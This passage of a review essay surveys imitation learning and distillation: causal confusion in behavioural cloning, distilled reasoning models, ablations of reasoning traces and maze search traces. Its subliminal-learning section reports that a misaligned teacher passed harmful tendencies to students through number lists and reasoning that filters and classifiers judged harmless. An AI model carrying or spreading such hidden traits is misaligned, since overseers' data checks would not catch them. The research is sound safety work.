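Gudibande and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. If ChatGPT names the winner of an election and the student has never learned who won, the student can't predict the name, but it can learn to answer confidently. On this account, imitation fails because the student lacks knowledge the teacher has and the training data rarely cover the tested task. That gives little reason to expect the same failure when the student already has most of the knowledge and the data concentrate on one skill, as in later work that successfully distilled reasoning.

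The conversations were also not filtered to remove wrong answers, so the experiment tests imitating a high-scoring model and is weaker evidence about imitating outputs that each scored well.

### The length of reasoning without its timing

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern more recently. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through RL, and their students were six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that learned from R1's written reasoning. For each problem, they compared the length of a model's reasoning with the time people needed to solve the problem. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher and 0.34 for the students. Instruction-tuned versions of the students' base models, which had not learned from R1, reached 0.53.

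The students matched the teacher's overall distribution of lengths but did not learn which problems the teacher spends longer on. On that measure, they resembled the teacher slightly less than the comparison models did (0.32 against 0.39, a difference that is not statistically significant). They also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that the students simply write more about everything.

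But average accuracy was higher, at 90.0% against 85.7%, and accuracy on syllogisms was 96.4% against 83.9%. The students had therefore learned something that helps produce correct answers, even though they lost the teacher's way of allocating effort. Perhaps that allocation mainly saves tokens and does little for accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement produces this allocation, but their comparison includes no model of the students' size that learned long reasoning through RL, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from other differences between teacher and student.

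### The brake light

Even a student with all the knowledge it needs can go wrong if it relies on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to predict a human driver's actions from camera images. This kind of training is called *behavioural cloning*, the counterpart of SFT for physical actions. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light predicts braking very well, and the network can learn to brake when the light is on while ignoring pedestrians.

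The fault appears only when the network drives. The dashboard light then comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so the car doesn't stop for anyone. A network with the same architecture but no view of the dashboard drives well, so seeing the dashboard made the first network worse.

Testing on more recordings of the human driver wouldn't reveal the problem, because in those recordings the light still comes on when the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues checked this in five control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to what the student sees. In Pong, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The student that saw this number predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but played worse. They also cite a driving simulation in which Wang and colleagues gave one of two otherwise identical students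 the car's past positions. That student predicted the demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but travelled about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be the features the student sees and $A$ the expert's action. Some of the features cause the action, and the rest are *nuisance variables* like the brake light. The previous state and action influence both the light and the current action, so the light and the action are correlated in the recordings. That correlation changes once the student is in control, but a pedestrian still has the same effect on what the expert would do. Behavioural cloning fits $p(A \mid X)$, the distribution of the expert's action given the observed features, but to drive well on its own the student needs $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the distribution of the action the expert would take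 if someone set the features directly.

### Choosing among possible causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages. Each of the $n$ features may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. They write a candidate as a vector $G$ of zeros and ones and train a single network to act under all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The product $X \odot G$ blanks out the features that $G$ leaves out, and the second input marks which features are missing. Training draws a random $G$ each time, so the network learns one policy that uses the brake light, one that ignores it, and so on for every combination of features.

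The recordings can't settle which policy is right, since the brake-light policy fits them as well as any other. The second stage therefore intervenes, in one of two ways. If an expert is available, the developer runs the policies, picks out the situations in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. If not, the developer lets the policies act and records the total reward $R_G$ of each run. The method fits a linear regression of reward on $G$, which gives each feature a weight, and then samples graphs with

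$$p(G) \propto \exp\langle w, G\rangle,$$

so it tries features that seem to raise the reward more often. The linear form makes the search feasible, because 30 features already give more than a billion graphs.

Choosing by reward worked best. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, it identified the correct graph and closed most of the gap to a student without the misleading feature after tens of runs. It also improved play on all three Atari games tested, where de Haan and colleagues first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 features, and removed the effect of the misleading number in two of them. Asking the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on Atari, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

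The remedy also needs features that separate causes from nuisances. Scrambling MountainCar's features with a random rotation lowered the score from −137 to −145 for the version that uses reward and from −140 to −165 for the version that uses expert queries. A language model's input has no ready-made list of separate features, so the method is hard to apply to language models.

So the most successful version of the fix used a small amount of learning from reward to choose among policies produced by imitation. Later work tried to avoid both rewards and further queries to the expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state and observe how the expert responds. They hide an observed feature from the imitator unless some part of the underlying state is statistically linked both to that feature and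 to the expert's next few actions. Under their assumptions, this never hides a feature the expert uses. They demonstrate the method on two simple control tasks.

Having the student practise also helps. In a review of earlier work, *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a proof that on-policy students can eventually recover the behaviour of an expert who sees things they don't, while off-policy students learn to rely on misleading features.

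### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that in many cases of causal confusion the misleading cue is the expert's previous action. For example, a 100-frame recording might show a driver waiting at a red light for 60 frames and then driving off. A student that always repeats the previous action would predict every frame correctly except the one where the light turns green, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

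They expect this *copycat problem* wherever the expert's successive actions are similar and the previous action can be inferred from the student's input. To detect it, they trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the network predicted the student's actions more accurately than the expert's. On Hopper, its error was an eighth as large for the student as for the expert. Some of the simulated running robots started at rest and never moved, because they kept repeating their previous action.

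Removing the history isn't a good solution, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. In five of the six tasks, students given two frames did better than students given one, even though they copied previous actions. Wen and colleagues instead trained the student against an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the student's internal features. The adversary also receives the current action, so the student isn't pushed to discard information that the two actions share. A further penalty discourages the student from passing on information it doesn't need.

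With both parts, the average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper (the expert scored 1,780) and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d (the expert scored 2,428). It barely changed on Humanoid, where every student scored far below the expert. De Haan and colleagues' method scored only 145 on Hopper with 100 runs in the environment. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's difficulty in separating the features. Their own method has the advantage that the misleading cue is specified in advance, and it gave no significant improvement on tasks with camera images.

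On Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward, to 683, but made the student's predictions of the expert's next action about ten times less accurate. This strongly supports the sceptics' main point, because the student that matched the expert's recorded actions less closely performed much better.

Yet imitation doesn't always push students towards repeating previous actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on newer robot policies. Older policies, which output a single best guess, repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did. But the actions of diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, depended on the previous ones 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did. Torne and colleagues got better results by training these policies to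 predict past actions as well as future ones, nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues' fix. Training a student to match an expert can therefore make it rely on a cue too much or too little, depending on how the student works.

### Two different mistakes

The brake-light driver is mistaken about what caused the expert's action, while a student that copies the stock phrase is mistaken about which of the teacher's actions caused the reward. Either mistake can occur without the other. A student might learn exactly when the teacher uses the phrase and use it in the same places, although it earns no reward. Another might copy the edge-case check, which does earn reward, without learning what prompts the teacher to write it.

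The remedies also differ. Asking an expert more questions can show that brake lights don't cause braking, but it can't show that a habit is useless, because the expert will repeat the habit. Filtering by reward can help with useless habits but not with the brake light, which still predicts braking just as well if a developer keeps only the recordings of safe trips.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, came across something close to the brake-light mistake when they trained student models to fix bugs by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful runs. For one student, the bug reports in the training runs included a failing test, which reduces the need to write a script that reproduces the bug. Given 500 ordinary reports, this student tried to reproduce the bug in only 127, while a student trained on reports without the test tried in 379. Every run in the first student's training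 set came with a test, so it could not learn from the data that skipping the script depended on having one.

It is hard to credit the right steps when a run has dozens of steps and a single score. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in a manual check of 20 coding-agent runs, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Filtering out failed runs therefore discards mostly sound steps. By the same reasoning, a successful run can contain steps that contributed nothing, and filtered imitation teaches those too. The paper uses a second language model to judge each step.

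### A coding agent and its teacher

SWE-agent-LM-32B, the main student model trained by Yang, Lieret and colleagues, offers a more direct test of the sceptical view. After training on 5,016 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 40.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, up from 6.8% before training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.2%.

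Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared 498 of the student's runs with 284 of the teacher's, describing each run as a sequence of actions such as searching, reading a file, editing and testing. The student used every type of action the teacher used. On a scale where 0 means identical, the difference in how often the two used each action was 0.25, compared with about 0.52 between different generations of the same model family and about 0.53 between runs of one model in two software frameworks.

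The student's successful runs looked only slightly more like the teacher's than its failures did. At the level of individual tool calls, passing runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's repertoire and failing runs 0.193. One might expect a larger gap if this resemblance made the student succeed. Oderinwale takes the difference, along with the more concentrated choice of actions in successful runs, as a sign that imitating the teacher's procedure could improve success rates. A sceptic could cite the same two numbers as evidence that the student has the teacher's manner whether or not it solves the problem.

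The gap of 0.011 does not establish either conclusion, because it is small and comes from one teacher and one student. Passing and failing runs also involve different problems, and easy bugs may call for a more standard set of actions.

More importantly, a trait that hardly varies between a student's runs can't explain why some pass and others fail, even if every success depends on it. An agent has to edit files to solve anything, for example, but it edits them in failed runs too. The rise from 6.8% to 40.2% is better evidence about whether imitation passes on causes of success. The score comes from running tests on the repaired code, so a student couldn't earn it by sounding like Claude, and imitation must have passed on some of the causes. Finding out which ones would take an intervention, such as making the student more or less like its teacher in one respect and comparing results on the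 same problems.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried one intervention of this kind. More than 25% of the student's runs contained at least ten similar commands in a row, usually opening one part of a file after another, compared with under 4% of the teacher's. These runs usually failed, and the pattern resembles the copycat problem. But when the researchers added warnings and made the student choose again until it did something else, repetition fell sharply and the success rate slipped to 38.4%. They concluded that repetition is probably a symptom of being stuck. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they changed the student's actions without retraining it, so it may still have had an underlying tendency to rely on its previous command.

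The result that best fits the sceptical view is the student's small gain in programming languages other than Python. On 300 problems in nine such languages, the student solved 8.4%, compared with 6.5% for its base model and 43% for its teacher. After looking through some of the runs, Yang, Lieret and colleagues suspected that the student had become better at working through multi-step tasks but sometimes wrote Python-like code in files that were clearly in another language. All its training problems were in Python, so the result could reflect a real but narrow skill as easily as surface imitation.

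A better measure of resemblance would separate the actions a task requires from those a model prefers. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for customer-service agents. It calls a tool mandatory if every model that completed the task used it, and optional otherwise. For example, cancelling a flight requires the cancellation tool, while looking up the booking again to double-check is optional. In a controlled distillation experiment, the student's tool-use habits became more like its teacher's and less like another model's, whereas ordinary similarity measures showed it becoming more like both. So the student had picked up habits specific to its teacher, beyond what any competent agent would do.

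But an optional feature can still be useful. In the coding example, the edge-case check triples the chance of passing, yet it could count as optional by this criterion because 18% of the passing programs skip it.

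## The view that imitation can recover what makes the teacher succeed

The sceptics' argument is about which parts of the teacher's text a student learns most easily. The case for imitation is about what the student still has to learn after that. The SFT loss on the teacher's outputs splits into two terms:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's writing is. Training the student can't change it, so training can reduce the loss only by shrinking the divergence. A student that has learned the stock phrase, the layout and that a check comes near the top can still reduce its loss by learning to predict which check comes next. Suppose there are eight kinds of check, all equally common, and the problem determines which one the teacher writes. Guessing among them then adds $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits per program to the student's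 loss.

Surface rules, such as testing for an empty list whenever the prompt mentions a list, can remove part of that penalty. But each new kind of function needs another rule, and functions that combine several kinds need still more. The procedure for working out which inputs would break the code stays the same size however varied the tasks become. With enough variety, a student of limited capacity predicts best by carrying out that procedure or an equivalent one. The student also keeps the surface features, since the best predictor of this teacher opens with the stock phrase 70% of the time. So the argument implies that imitation passes on both causes and correlates.

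Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the optimistic view more strongly in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They claim that training on long written reasoning forces a model to internalise causal structure instead of exploiting surface correlations. They give no evidence alongside this claim, and they also list severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the weaknesses of standard SFT.

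The argument holds only if the training tasks include cases where rival rules give different outputs, the student has enough capacity, and the teacher's outputs reveal its procedure. If the tasks are all list problems, the loss does not favour the general procedure over the rule about lists. Capacity includes knowledge as well as size, and the small models that imitated ChatGPT lacked much of the knowledge they needed.

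Long multiplication shows why it matters whether the outputs include the working. If a teacher multiplies eight-digit numbers and writes only the product, the student has to discover a method from the answers and then carry it out without writing down the steps. If the teacher writes out the working, each line follows from earlier ones by a simple step, and the student can learn one step at a time.

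### Matching an expert from observation alone

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when a learner can match an expert's performance without ever seeing the reward. They assume a known causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. Let $X$ be the expert's action and $Y$ the reward. The expert's performance is *imitable* if the learner can compute, from the recorded data, a policy $\pi$ for which

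$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every model that fits the graph. The left side is the distribution of reward when the learner acts, and the right side is the distribution when the expert acts.

In the easy case, the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's action, and no hidden factor affects both that action and another variable. The learner then earns the same reward as the expert by copying the expert's distribution of actions given those inputs. This is the formal justification for behavioural cloning.

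If the learner sees less than the expert did, it needs a set of inputs $Z$ that accounts for every link between the action $X$ and the reward $Y$ other than the action's own effects. Formally, $X$ and $Y$ must be independent given $Z$ once we delete the arrows leading out of $X$ in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation from the graph and the recordings is possible exactly when such a set exists, and that the policy to copy is then $P(x \mid z)$.

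In their example of failure, a drone films drivers from above. It records the positions and speeds of the cars, which we can simplify to a single variable $Z$ that is 0 or 1. It can't see the tail light $L$ of the car in front, which the driver also uses. $Z$ and $L$ are independent, each is 1 half the time, and the right action is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The driver always chooses the right action and gets a reward of 1. But in the recordings the action is 1 half the time whatever $Z$ is, so a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour acts at random and gets 0.5 on average. More recordings wouldn't help, and no other policy based on $Z$ alone would do better.

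Using more of the recorded information can also make imitation worse. In another version, the recordings include the speed of the car in front and the braking of a car on the left. The left-hand car's braking depends partly on the weather, which also affects the reward but isn't recorded. A learner that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a gap of 0.0018. A learner that used both inputs had a gap of 0.2937, because reacting to the left-hand car let the weather influence the learner's speed in a way that it never influenced the expert's.

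All this assumes that someone knows the causal graph. In de Haan and colleagues' example, the camera showed everything the driver reacted to, but the student had no information showing that the dashboard light wasn't one of the causes. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to find the causes automatically in a driving simulator. They compressed each overhead view into 128 variables and kept the two whose past values improved predictions of the expert's speed, a test known as Granger causality. The resulting driver got stuck at a standstill over 75% less often than earlier methods and had over 30% fewer collisions. However, the test is reliable only if the variables include everything that influences the expert's speed, because otherwise a brake light could pass it.

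A language model student usually sees the same prompt as its teacher, which is close to the easy case. The counterpart of the unseen tail light in the driving example is information that only the teacher receives, such as a search result that the developer leaves out of the training text. Hidden reasoning is somewhat different, because the teacher produces it from the same prompt. In principle, the student could give each answer the right probability without seeing the steps, though it would need more capacity. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee concerns performance, so a student could satisfy it while reaching its answers by a different method.

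### Learning to experiment by imitation

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents trained purely by imitation learned to run experiments and use the results. This is an exception to the argument by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference, that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations.

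Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. In each of the first five steps, the agent could set a variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. It then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The expert set each variable in turn, worked out the graph from the results and chose the best intervention. The student learned only to predict the expert's actions.

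In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The student still got close to the best possible reward. Its choices also agreed with the expert policy more often than with any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far or choosing a variable by its correlation with the target. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that episode, and the expert tested only those. The student tested the right five even for combinations missing from its training data.

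Passive data sufficed for two reasons. First, the recordings contained interventions and their results, so the student could see everything that determined the expert's final choice. Second, the student could intervene at test time. The graph changed in every episode, so the student learned a method for finding graphs and never had to learn a particular one from observation, which Pearl's argument rules out. The agents did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments or replaced them with passive observation of the variables.

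They also tested coverage directly by reducing the number of graph structures in the training data from the original 1,277. With 428, the student generalised less well to the held-out structures, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

Another experiment used a game about picking the odd one out. In the training data, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the expert's choices couldn't show which feature counted. Some students also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, while others were trained on explanations about texture. When the features later pointed to different objects, each group chose by the feature in its explanations. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, played a written version of a related game after four worked examples. It could handle a feature that had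 never been the relevant one in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These worlds were small and artificial, with practically unlimited demonstrations from a near-perfect expert. Lampinen and colleagues expect actively trained agents to develop more robust strategies, and they don't claim that misleading correlations are harmless.

### Distilled reasoning models

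Since 2025, student models trained on the outputs of reasoning models have provided evidence on harder tasks. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so their outputs reveal much more than a bare answer would. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduces R1, the teacher in Hu and colleagues' comparison, along with smaller students trained by SFT alone on 800,000 of its outputs. It also compares two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-32B, one trained to imitate R1 and the other trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems.

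| Benchmark | Imitating R1 | Direct RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

A program can check the answers on these benchmarks, so a confident tone does not raise the score. Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 had barely improved on such tests. Those trained on R1's outputs started from stronger base models, used training data that focused on such problems, and had a teacher that wrote out its steps.

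The comparison doesn't show that imitation is the better way to learn from the same experience, because R1 is a far larger model and its student inherited the results of its RL training. The gap also depends on how well the RL works. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a comparison by Mistral in which a distilled model with 24 billion parameters averaged 60.7, only slightly ahead of an RL-only version at 58.9. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a later RL recipe, DAPO, brought Qwen2.5-32B to an average of 93.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 91.4% for the student of R1. A weaker RL recipe reached 85.1%, possibly because its training questions were too easy.

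*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests whether students acquire something new or just become more consistent at what they could already do. It gives a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A 7-billion-parameter student of R1 stayed well above its base model as $k$ grew. The paper concludes that this student had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher, whereas RL left models within the range of what their base models could already reach. This agrees with the switch model's result that rare traits spread much faster through copying than through on-policy training.

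Other evidence suggests that students build on abilities they already have. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 with only 17,000 samples from R1. They got similar results with a method that updates fewer than 5% of the model's parameters. On OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark, a single attempt by a fine-tuned student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before training. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from training. A student may need some starting ability before imitation helps, even if it ends up solving problems that its base model would practically never solve.

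The newest results do not depend on seeing the teacher's reasoning. Developers of closed models usually hide the chain of thought, so *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trains the student on the teacher's actions alone, with the reasoning left blank. An added penalty keeps the student close to its original behaviour on its own text. When allowed to reason at test time, the student reasons in its own style but acts like the teacher.

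Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning improves the results further. A student with only 4 billion parameters, trained on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the summaries its interface returns, rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated apps. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 3% to 28%. So actions and brief summaries can convey much of what makes a teacher succeed, provided the student can supply its own reasoning. We can't tell from the scores whether that reasoning resembles Luna's.

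### Which part of a reasoning trace helps

A *reasoning trace* is the written reasoning that precedes an answer. It contains correct calculations, mistakes and phrases such as "wait", and its steps build on one another in order. To find out which of these features a student needs, researchers have altered traces before training students on them. This measures how a trait affects the student after training, unlike removing the trait from an output and scoring the output again.

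Li and colleagues started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model. They altered the traces in various ways and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They then averaged each copy's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
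| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

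Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Damaging the structure is clearly worse than altering the content, but the small differences in the table are hard to interpret. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and removing 20% of the keywords lowered the average slightly more than removing all of them. Their claim about content is also too strong, given the result when every digit was random. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound steps, much as failed coding runs do.

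Students trained on damaged traces can learn to sound as if they are reasoning without reasoning well. When two thirds of the steps were missing, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, yet it scored 53.5%. Students trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of their answers with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The keywords therefore behave like a correlate of success. They accompany useful reflection in the teacher's text, but a student can learn them without learning to reflect usefully, and can do nearly as well when they are missing.

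In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical RL training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed four reasoning habits more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

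Gandhi and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write traces that displayed chosen habits, fine-tuned the models on them and repeated the RL. After imitating traces that included abandoning failed approaches (backtracking), Llama improved about as much as Qwen, or more. It did equally well when all the traces reached wrong solutions. When the traces were empty or filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, so extra text alone didn't help.

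All these scores come after RL, so they don't show how much imitation achieves by itself. They suggest that imitation supplies habits the student rarely shows and RL then selects among them. When the traces displayed all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. But when the traces paired backtracking with just one of the weakened habits, that habit persisted.

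### Traces from the wrong maze

In both studies, students may have improved because they learned to carry out the reasoning that the traces describe. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on a task where a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising open square. Each trace listed the squares A* considered, with path-length estimates, and was followed by the correct path. For a second training set, they kept each maze and its correct path but swapped in the trace from a different maze.

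After training on 500,000 mazes, a model shown only solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. A model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%. A model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, though none of its traces was a valid search of the maze it was solving.

With a second type of training maze, the swapped traces did better than the correct ones, 89.1% against 56.2%. On cave-like mazes made by another method, the scores were 95.4% and 62.1%. In the intervention test, then, having a trace of this form greatly improved the student, but using the trace for the right maze made no difference or even lowered its score.

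In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, and swapping more of them raised it again, so the effect isn't simply that meaning is useless. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that students need consistent traces more than correct ones. Swapped traces also keep the format of a search and some general information about how mazes work, which may partly explain why they help.

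On familiar mazes, the students trained on correct traces learned to write like A*, and 97.7% of their correct solutions followed a valid trace. But they solved none of the cave-like mazes, whereas A* finds a path in any maze that has one. In a test that varied difficulty, their accuracy fell from 67.8% on new mazes within the training range to 16.2% on the hardest, and the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. So even many complete, correct records of a procedure did not get the students to adopt it in general, because training on one type of maze gave them too little coverage.

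RL with a reward that depended only on the path didn't restore the meaning of the traces either. For the model trained on correct traces from the second type of maze, RL raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The interventions by Li and Gandhi and their colleagues show that training on ordered steps, or on traces with useful habits, improves a student, but they don't show that the student's own steps do what the words describe. A student that writes "let me check this" may be checking, or it may find the answer some other way and benefit from writing text in a familiar form. In the mazes, the student must be doing something other than what its words describe, because it learned from traces unrelated to the maze it was given.

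The maze result also has limits. Valmeekam and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, but the task was still narrow. On Countdown, placeholder text didn't help, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, steps from other problems left the student worse than before training. But those steps came from many different solutions and didn't fit together, while a swapped maze trace is coherent throughout, so coherence could explain both outcomes. A more direct test would be to change an intermediate result in the student's own trace while it solves a problem and check whether the answer changes to match.

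## The view that a student takes on its teacher's traits whatever was rewarded

The third view holds that imitation makes the student more like the teacher overall, so the student can pick up traits that never appear in the outputs it imitates. Sceptics and defenders of imitation disagree about which parts of the teacher's text a student learns, but both assume that what it learns is in the text.

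Suppose the coding teacher also likes owls. It never mentions them in its programs, so in the switch model the selection and copying terms for this trait are both zero. But the weights that make it like owls may also slightly affect how it names variables and writes comments. If the student and teacher started as copies of the same model, the weight changes that best reproduce thousands of these choices may also make the student like owls. The switch model leaves out this overlap between traits. Keeping only programs that pass the tests may not remove the effect, because those programs contain the same small choices.

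### Owls from numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that this happens in language models. The researchers gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) saying that it loves owls. They then had it continue lists of random numbers and kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the system prompt, and asked it in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

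When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the published version. A student whose teacher had no favourite mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control is needed because fine-tuning on number lists could by itself change a model's answers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

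Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote out reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless-looking reasoning. The student trained on these also became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

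Cloud and colleagues checked by hand and with language models whether the filter had missed some hint about owls, and neither method reliably found the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the experiment and trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

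The best evidence against a hidden hint is that the effect depends on the student's starting weights. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. A hint with a general meaning should have changed both students. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### The theorem

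Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. A simplified version shows the idea. Let the teacher take one small gradient step on its own loss $L_T$, which might be low when a model names owls. Its weights move by $\Delta_T = -\epsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. Now choose any inputs at all, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on those inputs with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

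$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T.$$

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give this as the core of the proof. Multiplying by the teacher's own movement gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0, \qquad \nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \le 0.$$

The first expression means that the student never moves away from the teacher in weight space. The second means that, to first order, the student's step never raises the teacher's loss, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. The result also holds when squared error is replaced by a loss on token probabilities, because this adds a weighting matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$ and the product still can't be negative.

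For example, suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is $u+v$, and its output on the number task is $v$. A step that increases the liking raises each weight by 0.1, so the teacher's liking becomes 0.2. A student that starts from the same weights and matches the teacher's number output moves $v$ to 0.1, which raises its own liking to 0.1. If another student started with $v$ at 0.3, matching the teacher would lower $v$ to 0.1 and reduce that student's liking for owls. So the student needs to start from the same weights as the teacher, or close to them, to pick up the teacher's liking for owls.

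The guarantee is weak in several ways. It covers only a single small step, and the student may not move if the teacher's change has no effect on the chosen inputs. It also assumes that the teacher's trait came from a change to its weights. In the owl experiment, the trait came from a prompt and the teacher's weights hadn't changed, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. It fits better when a developer fine-tunes a model and then uses its outputs to train a new copy of the same base. The theorem doesn't cover the Qwen students of DeepSeek-R1, because they started from different weights than their teacher.

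### Learning digits from noise

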